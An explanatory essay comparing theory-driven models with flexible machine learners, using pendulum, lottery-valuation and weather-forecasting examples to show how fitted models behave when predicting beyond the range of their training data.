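# Brute-force machine learning and theory-driven models: when fitting data without a known functional form is dangerous

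## Two ways to build a predictive model

A predictive model is a rule that uses measured quantities to estimate one that is not yet known. A lender's model uses a borrower's record of bills and payments to estimate the chance of a default, and a weather model uses today's temperatures, pressures and winds to estimate tomorrow's. Almost every such model contains numbers that its builders set by comparing its output with past cases, a step statisticians call fitting the model to data.

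One way to build a predictive model is to start with an equation that the field already trusts and use data only to set a few constants in it. The type of equation, leaving aside the values of its constants, is called the functional form, and a model is theory-driven if its functional form comes from knowledge of the process. Another way is to start with a flexible learner, a method such as a neural network or a random forest that can fit almost any pattern, and have a computer search for the pattern that best fits the data. "Brute-force" machine learning is an informal name for relying on a flexible learner and plenty of data and computing power when no equation is available or nobody has looked for one.

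### What fitting involves

Both approaches fit into one framework, which Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, sets out for economists. An analyst has inputs $x$ and wants to predict an outcome $y$. In Liang's running example $x$ describes a lottery, meaning a list of prizes and their probabilities, and $y$ is the certain payment that a person would consider equal in value to the lottery. The analyst collects $n$ past cases and chooses a loss $\ell$, a formula that scores how bad it is to predict one number when the truth was another. The square of the gap between them is a common choice. The analyst also chooses a set of candidate functions $\mathcal{F}$. Fitting then means finding the candidate with the smallest average loss on the data:

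$$f^* \in \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

In practice, modellers have to restrict the candidate functions somehow. If any function were allowed, a rule that memorised the $n$ cases and returned random numbers everywhere else would score as well as any other. According to Liang, the two traditions differ in how they restrict the candidates. Economists choose a small $\mathcal{F}$ with a structure they can interpret, while machine learning researchers choose a huge one that a computer can still search efficiently.

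Take a small set first. A classic model of choice under risk has a single constant, $\alpha$, and values a lottery with prizes $z_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ at

$$f_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i z_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

(Liang calls this constant absolute risk aversion, though economists usually call the power formula constant *relative* risk aversion.) When $\alpha$ is 1, the person values a lottery at its average payout. A lower $\alpha$ means a stronger dislike of risk. Suppose someone values an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at 25 dollars. That one answer sets $\alpha$ at 0.5, and the model then gives a value for every other lottery with positive prizes, including ones unlike any the person has faced. For example, it values a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 dollars at 10 dollars.

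The formula has this reach because it restricts how people can behave. It assumes that they judge probabilities correctly and treat losses the same way as gains. If either assumption is wrong, no value of $\alpha$ will match their behaviour, a fault known as misspecification. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory dropped both assumptions and predicted better from the same inputs.

A random forest predicts from the same data without any built-in concept of preference, using many decision trees. Each tree sorts the lotteries into small groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lottery has a negative prize, and predicts the average value that people in the data gave to each group. The algorithm grows every tree on a different random resample of the data and averages their predictions. A neural network is similarly flexible, but it passes weighted sums of the inputs through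 layers of simple nonlinear units. With enough units, even one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. With enough data, either method will predict lottery values well, but nobody can identify a motive by inspecting several hundred averaged trees. A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output in terms they understand.

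Flexible learners can overfit, which means they reproduce accidents of their data along with the real pattern. The standard guard is a held-out test, in which the analyst sets some of the data aside, fits the model on the rest, and measures the loss on the held-out part. When data are scarce, the analyst can use cross-validation, which involves splitting the data into, say, ten parts, holding out each in turn, and averaging the ten results. Both methods estimate the error only on new cases from the same source, and much of the dispute over flexible learners is about how they perform on cases from other sources.

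Flexible learners also make good measuring instruments for theories. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed in 2022, as Liang reports, to score an economic model by its completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{best}}}$$

Here the baseline is a naive guess, such as the lottery's average payout, and a flexible learner's error can approximate the lowest error achievable with the same inputs. A score of 0.25 means that the theory captures a quarter of the predictable variation that the naive guess misses. Economic models were nearly complete in several laboratory settings, including how people value two- and three-outcome lotteries and how often they cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. So a small candidate set need not reduce accuracy much, at least where the inputs are few and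 the theory is mature. With larger data sets, flexible learners might still predict better than the theories.

### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known account of the split is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which described two cultures. Data modellers assume that a stated random process, such as a linear equation plus noise, produced the data, and they estimate its constants. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on held-out cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers and thought this was seriously harming the field.

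Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, which may differ from nature's. The usual checks often fail to reveal the difference. In a simulation with seven input variables, Breiman found that standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. Many different models can also fit the same data about equally well. Choosing the best five of thirty variables for a linear equation means comparing about 140,000 equations, and many of them typically have an error within 1% of the lowest but imply that different variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same crime differently. The effect also occurs in more flexible models. Breiman trained one small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and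 got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

The main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 measurements each. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the default equation for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine, lowered this to 17.4%, and a random forest lowered it to 12.3%. The regression picked out variables 7 and 11 as important, while the forest picked out 12 and 17. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than the regression on all 19. The sample is small (the gap between the forest and the full regression is about eight patients), but the example is fair evidence that a model that is easy to interpret but inaccurate can mislead readers about causes.

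The forest beat a convenient default, not a theory. Analysts use that logistic equation by habit, and nobody derived it from the workings of the liver. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) makes the related criticism that Breiman repeatedly conflates data models in general with simple equations that have a fixed list of constants. The forest's result therefore does not show that it would beat an equation that has survived decades of experiments.

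Miller, Foti and Fox (2021), in *Breiman's two cultures*, accordingly add a third kind of model, the mechanistic model, which scientists derive from what they know about causes. Epidemiology supplies a standard example, the SIR model. It divides a population of $N$ people into the susceptible ($S$), the infected ($I$) and the removed ($R$), who have recovered or died:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

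The equations follow from the idea that infection spreads through contact between infected and susceptible people. The modeler uses data only to set the infection rate $\beta$ and the removal rate $\gamma$.

Miller and colleagues picture the three kinds of model as corners of a space, representing simplicity, flexibility and scientific knowledge, with most useful models somewhere in between. Their work on type 1 diabetes shows why someone might want to combine these qualities. They wanted to forecast blood glucose under insulin doses and meal schedules other than the ones a patient had followed. A neural network often forecast a large rise in glucose after a large dose of insulin, which is physiologically absurd. A likely reason is that patients inject around meals, when glucose is about to rise anyway. A simple statistical time-series model made the same mistake, so flexibility alone was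 not the cause. Neither model had any built-in information about what insulin does. A physiological simulator included that information but was too rigid to match readings from people who misreport meals and move about, so the team built a hybrid model in which a flexible part adjusts the simulator's constants over time. Daoud and Dubhashi (2020), in *Statistical modeling*, go as far as to call such mixing a culture of its own.

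The journal printed several replies alongside Breiman's article. The British statistician D. R. Cox conceded, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical approach can be better for tasks such as short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood warning. But Cox wrote that prediction is often "under quite different conditions from the data", as when forecasting the progress of an epidemic of a new brain disease, or the effect on cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Past cases bear on such questions only indirectly, and prediction becomes increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Brad Efron of Stanford objected to black-box prediction as a goal: "The whole point of science is to open up black boxes". Efron also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers put more effort into tuning an exciting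 new method than a dull standard one.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, sided with Breiman but cautioned that a held-out test normally uses a random sample of today's population, and "things do change". The company rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months for this reason. Yet Hoadley also described a large scoring model, with 162 fitted weights, only one of them statistically significant, that continued to beat a smaller one on samples taken one, two and three years later.

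Breiman's rejoinder conceded more than its reputation suggests. Breiman answered "I agree" to Cox's passage about different conditions, and accepted simple data models wherever the science of the mechanism is known well enough to determine everything except the constants, which is nearly the definition of a theory-driven model. In reply to Hoadley, Breiman said that the remedy for change is to gather data in the new conditions and refit. That works for a lender, who sees new repayments every month, but not for Cox's X-ray question, because there are no data to gather until somebody cuts the X-rays.

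In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) identifies the weak point in cross-validation as its assumption that the test cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases that matter. Kass finds this assumption appropriate in many technological, business and policy settings but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings", where researchers trust a result once it has held up across different instruments, experiments and even species.

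### The "end of theory"

Breiman wanted a larger set of tools. Chris Anderson went much further in a 2008 *Wired* essay, "The end of theory: the data deluge makes the scientific method obsolete". The essay became the standard reference for the view that enough data and computing power could replace theorising in science.

*Big data need big theory too* (Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield, 2016) is one of the fullest answers. It argues that learning algorithms, however deep, fit curves to existing data, so they may interpolate well between known cases but cannot be relied on outside them. Even interpolation works only if the quantity being predicted varies fairly smoothly. For example, someone who measures the height of a golf course at random spots will probably get the slopes right and miss every hole. More data would help, but biological systems have so many possible states that even the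 largest data sets cover only a tiny fraction of them. Particle physicists needed petabytes of data to find the Higgs boson, but they also needed a theory to decide where to look.

Their most telling example is one of Coveney's own successes. In the 1990s he used neural networks to predict how long a cement slurry would take to thicken from the infrared spectrum of the dry powder. The method worked well enough to become a commercial product, but the three write that it has "not brought us one iota closer to understanding" the chemistry, so it gives no guidance to anyone who wants to design a new cement. The example supports their point about understanding better than their point about reliability, since the predictor evidently worked on customers' cements. They run no experiment to test their claim that machine-learning models fail outside their training range. They argue for it from principle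 and from a few cases, such as Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated influenza from web searches and overshot the peak.

### Whether any learner is free of theory

Another objection to Anderson's idea, from philosophers of science, is that theory-free learning does not exist. Andrews (2024), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, describes the decisions people make before any algorithm runs. They judge that a phenomenon exists and that instruments can measure it, and they decide whether to record it as a category or a quantity, how often to sample it, at what magnification, and what to leave out. The resulting numbers mean nothing until a person relates them back to the world. The learning algorithm also has assumptions built in. Mathematicians have proved in the "no free lunch" theorems that no single method of generalising from examples does best on every possible problem, so a method that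 succeeds must be biased towards the kinds of pattern its subject contains. Andrews grants that the theorems hold only in a very artificial setting but thinks the lesson also applies outside it.

One of Breiman's own algorithmic models relied on chemistry. In a consulting project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he set out to detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, the pattern of fragments that the compound leaves when it breaks apart. Standard statistical methods performed poorly, but his decision tree reached 95% accuracy using 1,500 yes-or-no questions that the project team had designed after researching how chlorine appears in such spectra.

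In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini accept that scientists need knowledge of their field to use a machine-learning model, and that theory enters the model through the way curators prepared the data. But they argue that someone can build the model with complete indifference to the subject. Writing down the SIR equations requires thinking about how infections spread. By contrast, an engineer who has trained an image-recognition network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can retrain it on knee scans to find arthritis without learning anything about knees. Older methods needed an expert to pick out the relevant features of an image, such as the thickness of the cortex, but modern networks increasingly find features themselves. A footnote limits the claim to accuracy on data with the same distribution as the training data.

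The two camps mean somewhat different things by "theory", and that difference matters more to the question of danger than which camp is right. Choosing the variables in a dataset takes knowledge, but it does not supply the equation that links them. A machine-learning model can therefore depend heavily on theory in Andrews's sense and still have no functional form to constrain its predictions outside the range of its data.

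### The argument for danger

These disputes provide the material for a specific argument that fitting data without a known functional form is dangerous. The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. For instance, a machine-learning model's errors harm no one if they occur only where nobody uses its predictions, and they give no reason to prefer theory if no equation would have done better there.

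1. **Data fix a flexible learner's output only near the data.** Where past cases are plentiful, candidates that fit badly drop out of the search. Where there are none, candidates that disagree wildly with one another can have the same average loss.
2. **People will use the model away from the data, or to choose actions that nobody has tried.** Cox's questions about the epidemic and the X-rays are of this sort, and so is a patient's question about a new dose of insulin.
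3. **A known functional form would have held there.** It is not enough that some true equation exists. Someone must know it, and it must stay true under the new conditions.
4. **The error will do harm before anyone notices.** The model returns its wrong answer in the same format as its right ones, and the damage comes before the outcomes that would expose it.

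## What a fitted model says beyond its data

The argument that fitting data without a known functional form is dangerous began with the premise that data determine a flexible learner's output only near the data. Testing this premise requires a definition of "near" and some cases where the correct answer far from the data is known.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

The usual definition is geometric. Treat each past case as a point whose coordinates are its inputs, and label the points $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Their convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages:

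$$\text{hull} = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0, \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1 \Big\}$$

With one input, the hull is the range from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls a prediction interpolation if the new input lies inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolation otherwise. Extrapolation can therefore involve new combinations of values as well as new values. Suppose an experimenter times short pendulums with both narrow and wide swings, but long pendulums only with narrow ones. Predicting the period of the longest pendulum on the widest swing is extrapolation, even though the length and the angle both appear in the data.

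Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, instead count a prediction as extrapolation if the input lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that the source of the training data could have produced. The two definitions usually agree, but if every training pendulum is shorter than 0.4 m or longer than 0.7 m, a 0.55 m pendulum is inside the hull but outside the support.

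### Why data cannot choose the function

A student times a pendulum at ten lengths: 0.1 m, 0.2 m and so on up to 1 m. Suppose that a function $T(L)$ passes through all ten results. Then so does every function of the form

$$T_c(L) = T(L) + c\,(L-0.1)(L-0.2)\cdots(L-1.0)$$

because the added term is zero at each measured length. The constant $c$ can be any number, so infinitely many functions fit the data perfectly, and between them they give every possible answer at 4 m. Setting $c$ to about 1/231,000 adds one second to the predicted period at 4 m. Between 0.1 m and 1 m, the same term never changes the period by as much as a ten-billionth of a second, so timing more pendulums in that range would not expose it either.

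The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about words in 1955. He defined an object as "grue" if someone observes it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colours for the first emerald dug up after the date. To the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date, Goodman replied that for people who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", the definition of "green" would need one. His own solution was to favour the terms that people have long used in making predictions, a criterion based on how people have used language rather than on the properties of emeralds.

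Many functions can fit the same data, so choosing among them requires information or assumptions beyond the data. A physicist can use a physical law to choose, but with a flexible learner, the algorithm determines which function is selected, whether or not the user knows how.

### A pendulum at 4 metres

For small swings, Newton's laws give the period of a pendulum of length $L$ as

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

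The student uses the ten measurements only to estimate $g$, the acceleration due to gravity, at about 9.81 metres per second squared. The formula then gives a period of 2.0 seconds at 1 m and 4.0 seconds at 4 m, since quadrupling the length doubles the period.

The two models compared here lack the formula. One is a random forest. The other follows the measured curve up to 1 m and then continues in a straight line at its slope at that point. With enough measurements between 0.1 m and 1 m, both would do well on held-out data from that range. The last row of the table is for a pendulum as long as the one Léon Foucault hung in the Panthéon in Paris.

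| Length | Formula | Random forest | Straight line from 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.0 s | about 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 4 m | 4.0 s | about 2.0 s | 5.0 s |
| 67 m | 16.4 s | about 2.0 s | 68.2 s |

The formula predicts long pendulums more accurately because Newton's laws hold for them too. The student's data contain no evidence of that. Physicists learned it from other experiments.

The formula has its own limits, however. The exact equation of motion for a swing of angle $\theta$ is

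$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta$$

and the short formula comes from replacing $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, measured in radians. That is accurate for a few degrees. At 90 degrees, though, the sine is 1 and the angle is 1.57, so the approximation greatly overstates the pull back towards the centre. The true period of a pendulum released from 90 degrees is about 18% longer than the formula gives: 2.37 seconds at 1 m instead of 2.01.

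Refitting does not fix this. If the student used only 90-degree swings, the best-fitting value of $g$ would be about 7.0, which would give the right periods for those swings at every length but the wrong periods for narrow ones. No single value of $g$ would fit a mixture of angles, so the formula is misspecified. A random forest given both length and angle, and trained on plenty of wide swings, would predict the periods of new wide swings more accurately than the formula for pendulums of similar lengths.

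The forest would still fail at 4 m, where it could predict no more than about 2.4 seconds for a 90-degree swing with a true period of 4.7 seconds. The straight-line model, fitted only to narrow swings, predicts 5.0 seconds, which is closer than the formula's 4.0, but only because two unrelated errors partly cancel. The exact equation handles both the length and the angle, so we can fix a wrong form here by using a better one, but in many fields nobody has a better one.

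### How trees and networks continue

The forest's line is flat because each tree predicts one average value for each group of inputs. The outermost group has no outer limit, so a tree predicts the same value for every input beyond the data, and the average over the trees is also constant. In the pendulum example, that constant is slightly below 2.0 seconds because some of the trees' random resamples omit the longest pendulum. A standard forest also cannot predict a value higher than the highest in its training data, so it cannot forecast the size of record-breaking weather events.

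Many neural networks continue in straight lines instead. In the common ReLU design, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Each unit's output is a straight line with one kink, so the whole network is a function made of straight pieces, with a constant slope beyond the last kink. If a network fitted to the pendulum data has its last kink at 0.8 m, its final piece has the average slope of the curve between 0.8 m and 1 m, and it predicts about 5.2 seconds at 4 m.

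The output of any ReLU network eventually becomes linear in every direction, because the network has a finite number of linear pieces. Xu and colleagues proved that this happens quickly for an idealised network with one hidden layer, infinitely many units and infinitesimal training steps. Along any direction away from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. They then trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and sums of square roots (the pendulum formula is a square root).

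The networks could extrapolate a linear function, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant, or restricted some inputs to a single sign, the networks often went wrong. An ordinary linear regression needs much less variety in its data because it can fit only linear functions. Xu and colleagues connect this to a familiar problem in image recognition. If the training photographs show camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may get those combinations wrong.

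In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other kinds of unit. They trained three small networks to reproduce $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3, then examined their output outside that range. At $x = 6$ the correct output is 36, but a ReLU network that continues at the slope it has reached at 3 gives about 27. The network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other.

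The third network used GELU units, which are standard in the transformer networks behind language models. A GELU unit is flat on one side and rises on the other. Fitting a symmetrical curve normally takes units facing both ways, and 14 of the 15 GELU networks in a further test grew without limit in both directions. At inputs of 200 and −200, one network's output was between 1,100 and 1,200, while the correct value was 40,000. For inputs between 3 and 6, however, the GELU network stayed closer to the true curve than the other two did. Accuracy just outside the data is therefore weak evidence of accuracy farther out.

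Rocha and colleagues also increased a small ReLU network's training data from 5 evenly spaced points to 150. This cut its error inside the training range about eightfold, but the number of kinks it used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points helped mainly by moving the kinks to better places. They could not help outside the training range, where there were no points to fit.

Some targets can be extrapolated well. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value of $x$ continues it almost perfectly, because the target consists of two straight pieces and the training data include the corner between them. Both conditions matter. A network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if its data cover only three of them, it will not produce the rest. Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises beyond its training distribution *only* when its structure is equivalent to that of the process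 behind the data. This is plausible if the model must stay right at any distance from the data. It is too strict as a practical rule, since their own GELU network had the wrong structure and was still usable for some distance.

Networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often behave differently. Kang and colleagues, whose work Rocha and colleagues summarise, found on eight datasets that networks' predictions tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the single answer that, if given for every input, would have the lowest average loss on the training data. Rocha and colleagues consider this more dangerous in one respect than a straight line that continues to extreme values, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion.

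These results support the premise but also correct it. A flexible learner's output far from the data is usually not random. It follows a functional form, flat or straight, that comes with the algorithm and has no connection to the subject. Users can supply a better one. If the student gives a ReLU network the logarithm of the length and asks for the logarithm of the period, the pendulum formula becomes a straight line with slope one half:

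$$\log T = \tfrac{1}{2}\log L + \log\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{g}}$$

A network that learned this line could continue it correctly to 4 m. Xu and colleagues recommend remedies like this, which build the required curve into the inputs or the network's design. They add that finding the right curve takes either knowledge of the field or an extensive search. Anyone who takes logarithms of both quantities because they expect a power law has already assumed most of the theory.

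### Lotteries in 44 groups of people

Pendulums are an easy case for theory, because physicists know the exact equation. Theories of human choice are much less secure, and it is not obvious that they carry over to new settings any better than a flexible learner does. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested this for choice under risk. (The first author is the economist Isaiah Andrews, not the Andrews who wrote *The Immortal Science of ML*.)

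They gathered data from 14 experimental papers covering 44 subject pools (groups of people who took part in the same experiment). One paper supplied 30 of the pools, each from a different country. Each pool had between 72 and 8,906 observations. In each observation, a person put a value on a lottery with two possible prizes, as in Liang's running example. The only inputs were the two prizes and the probability of the larger one.

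The study compared two economic theories with two flexible learners. Expected utility theory is the one-constant model of choice introduced earlier. The version of prospect theory used here has four constants: two bend the value of gains and losses, and two ($\delta$ and $\gamma$) replace the stated probability $p$ with a weight

$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

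The flexible learners were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts mainly from the most similar cases in the data.

The researchers first ran conventional ten-fold cross-validation within each pool. Each flexible learner beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

They then fitted each model on one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools. The error in the second pool is the model's transfer error. Some pools are harder to predict than others for any method, so the researchers divided the transfer error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second pool. If $f_A$ is the model fitted on pool $A$, $f^m_B$ is method $m$ fitted on pool $B$, and $e(f, B)$ is the error of $f$ on pool $B$, then

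$$\text{normalized transfer error} = \frac{e(f_A, B)}{\min_m \, e(f^m_B, B)}$$

This name comes from an earlier draft by Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023); the 2025 version calls the measure transfer shortfall. A value of 1 means that the imported model did as well as the best locally fitted model. The comparison slightly disadvantages imported models, because the denominator measures how well the local models fit the same data they were fitted on.

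| Method | Average error within a pool, relative to the forest | Normalized transfer error, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1.00 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

At their best, all four methods carried over to new pools almost perfectly. In the bad cases, the forest's error could be more than six times the best achievable, while prospect theory's was rarely more than 2.6 times. Expected utility had the largest error within pools but the lowest upper limit on error across them, so a held-out test within a pool would have ranked the safest method last. If the 44 pools are like random draws from a larger population of pools, each of these ranges will cover the error for a new pair of pools at least 86% of the time.

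The forest had a lower transfer error than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, and in many others the two errors were close. But prospect theory was rarely much worse than the forest, whereas in the most extreme pair the forest's error was about 32 times as large as prospect theory's.

Overfitting to the quirks of one group of people is probably not the main reason flexible learners transfer worse. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with the 30 country samples, nearly all of which used the same 28 lotteries. If it were the main reason, the gap between methods should have appeared here too. Instead, the gap nearly vanished when both pools faced the same lotteries. The ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable across methods, even though the people came from countries as different as Japan, Nigeria and Peru.

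They then reversed the design, keeping the people the same and varying the lotteries. They took 24 lotteries that all 30 countries had used, combined the answers from every country, and treated each lottery as a separate setting. The theories outperformed the models by a wider margin than in the main study, and they still did better when the models trained on three or five lotteries instead of one.

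A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. A decision tree trained on that single case predicts 3 dollars for every lottery. Expected utility theory also fits the case exactly. If a second group values the same lottery at 4 dollars, both models are wrong by one dollar. But suppose the new lottery pays 20 dollars with a probability of one in ten and 10 dollars otherwise, and people value it at 11. The tree still predicts 3, which is less than the lottery's worst prize. With the constant that fits the first answer ($\alpha \approx 0.58$ in the formula from the previous section), expected utility predicts about 10.9. (The paper gives 10.8, from a constant that does not quite fit the first answer.)

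In three pools, the probability varied but the two prizes did not. A further analysis found that when the models were trained on one of these pools, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for all other pairs. The three pools account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or about 7%, so they may be responsible for much of the forest's worst 5%, which the figure of 6.42 reflects. The gap between the models is therefore less general than that figure suggests. A user could have avoided many of the worst cases by checking whether the training prizes varied. Training on three pools instead of one narrowed the gap but did not close it.

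With only one training pool, tuning flexible learners by cross-validation within it, as people usually do, made them transfer worse than leaving their settings at the defaults. The main comparison therefore uses the defaults.

The study covers only one kind of decision with three inputs, and researchers have refined prospect theory for decades on lotteries much like these. The study also does not show that theories transfer better because they are rigid, since the four-constant version of prospect theory can reproduce most patterns of lottery values. The theories added a relation between one lottery and another, which the forest had to learn from the lotteries it was given.

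### When almost everything is extrapolation

Many modern models have thousands of inputs instead of three, which raises a serious objection. Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about 100 inputs, practically every new case lies outside the convex hull of the training data, even when it comes from the same source. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ is greater than $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if it is smaller. At $d = 100$, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

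Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. In one test, they used a trained network to summarise each image in 512 numbers, then kept only 30 of them. Even then, only about 14% of the test images of handwritten digits fell inside the hull of the training images, as did about 1% of the test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Neural networks still classify such images very well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that today's models extrapolate all the time and that extrapolation, in this sense, does not indicate poor performance. If so, the pendulum might be a misleading example.

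The objection is a sound criticism of the hull test. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) likewise concludes that the test becomes useless once there are more inputs than cases. But a point can be outside the hull and still be close to the data. If training points are spaced around a circle, their hull is a polygon, and any new point on the circle falls just outside it unless it coincides with an old one. Yet the new point sits between two near neighbours, and a learner can predict well from them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) similarly observes that points in high-dimensional spaces concentrate near the edge, so even new cases from the same source require extrapolation. Images seem to lie outside the hull but close to the data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all the test images it examined lay outside the hull, but describes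 the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

The definition based on support separates the harmless cases from the others. A held-out photograph comes from the same source as the training photographs, so it lies within the support, and a held-out test measures the network's error on such cases. If every training pendulum is 1 m or shorter, a 4 m pendulum lies outside both the hull and the support, and no held-out test on short pendulums measures the error at that length. The premise should therefore refer to the conditions the data cover, not to the hull. High dimension cannot explain the lottery results either, since each lottery had only three inputs.

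Extrapolation is harder to spot when a model has many inputs. If the only input is a length and the data stop at 1 m, a prediction for 4 m is clearly outside them. With hundreds of inputs, each value may look ordinary while the combination is unlike anything in the data, and checking the inputs one at a time will not reveal this.

This matters particularly when a computer searches for the inputs with the best predicted outcome, since the search may return a point where the prediction is good only because the model is wrong. Engineers sometimes confine such searches to the hull of the training data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that this can be too conservative when there are many inputs, and describes an enlarged hull as an alternative. How far to enlarge it depends on how far the fitted pattern continues, which cannot be determined from the training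 data alone.

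## Weather and climate forecasts in unseen conditions

Weather forecasting is a good test of how far a fitted pattern holds beyond the data it was fitted to, because physicists know the main equations, machine-learning models now compete every day with forecasts based on them, and the weather somewhere in the world regularly goes beyond anything on record.

### How the two kinds of forecast work

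A physics-based forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure only parts of it, so forecasters combine the measurements with a recent forecast to fill the gaps. The result, called an analysis, gives the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. A computer then uses the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast. Modellers use approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell, and tune the constants in them.

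The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading system, whose single high-resolution forecast is called HRES. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The spread among them indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

A learned forecast uses a neural network in place of the physical equations. Its builders train the network on decades of past states to predict each state from an earlier one, typically 6 or 12 hours before. To forecast ten days ahead, they give the network today's analysis and repeatedly feed its output back in as the next input. This can take minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas a physics-based system needs a supercomputer.

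The learned models depend a good deal on physics-based ones. Most of them train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces by running one fixed version of its physics-based model over the whole period and correcting it with observations. Most learned forecasts also start from a physics-based analysis. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the first models to forecast directly from observations are only now emerging. Learned and physics-based forecasts therefore differ mainly in how they compute the next state of the atmosphere from the current one.

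### Storms and records beyond the training data

One way to test extrapolation is to remove the extremes from the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, and then tested it on category 5 storms. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as before, but it could not forecast these storms accurately. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some of its skill there, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned from storms elsewhere.

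Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on real record-breaking weather. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each cell of a global grid and each calendar month. They then looked for land cells that broke these records in 2018 and 2020. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many came from neighbouring cells in the same event.

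The learned models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three forecast wind more accurately. But HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

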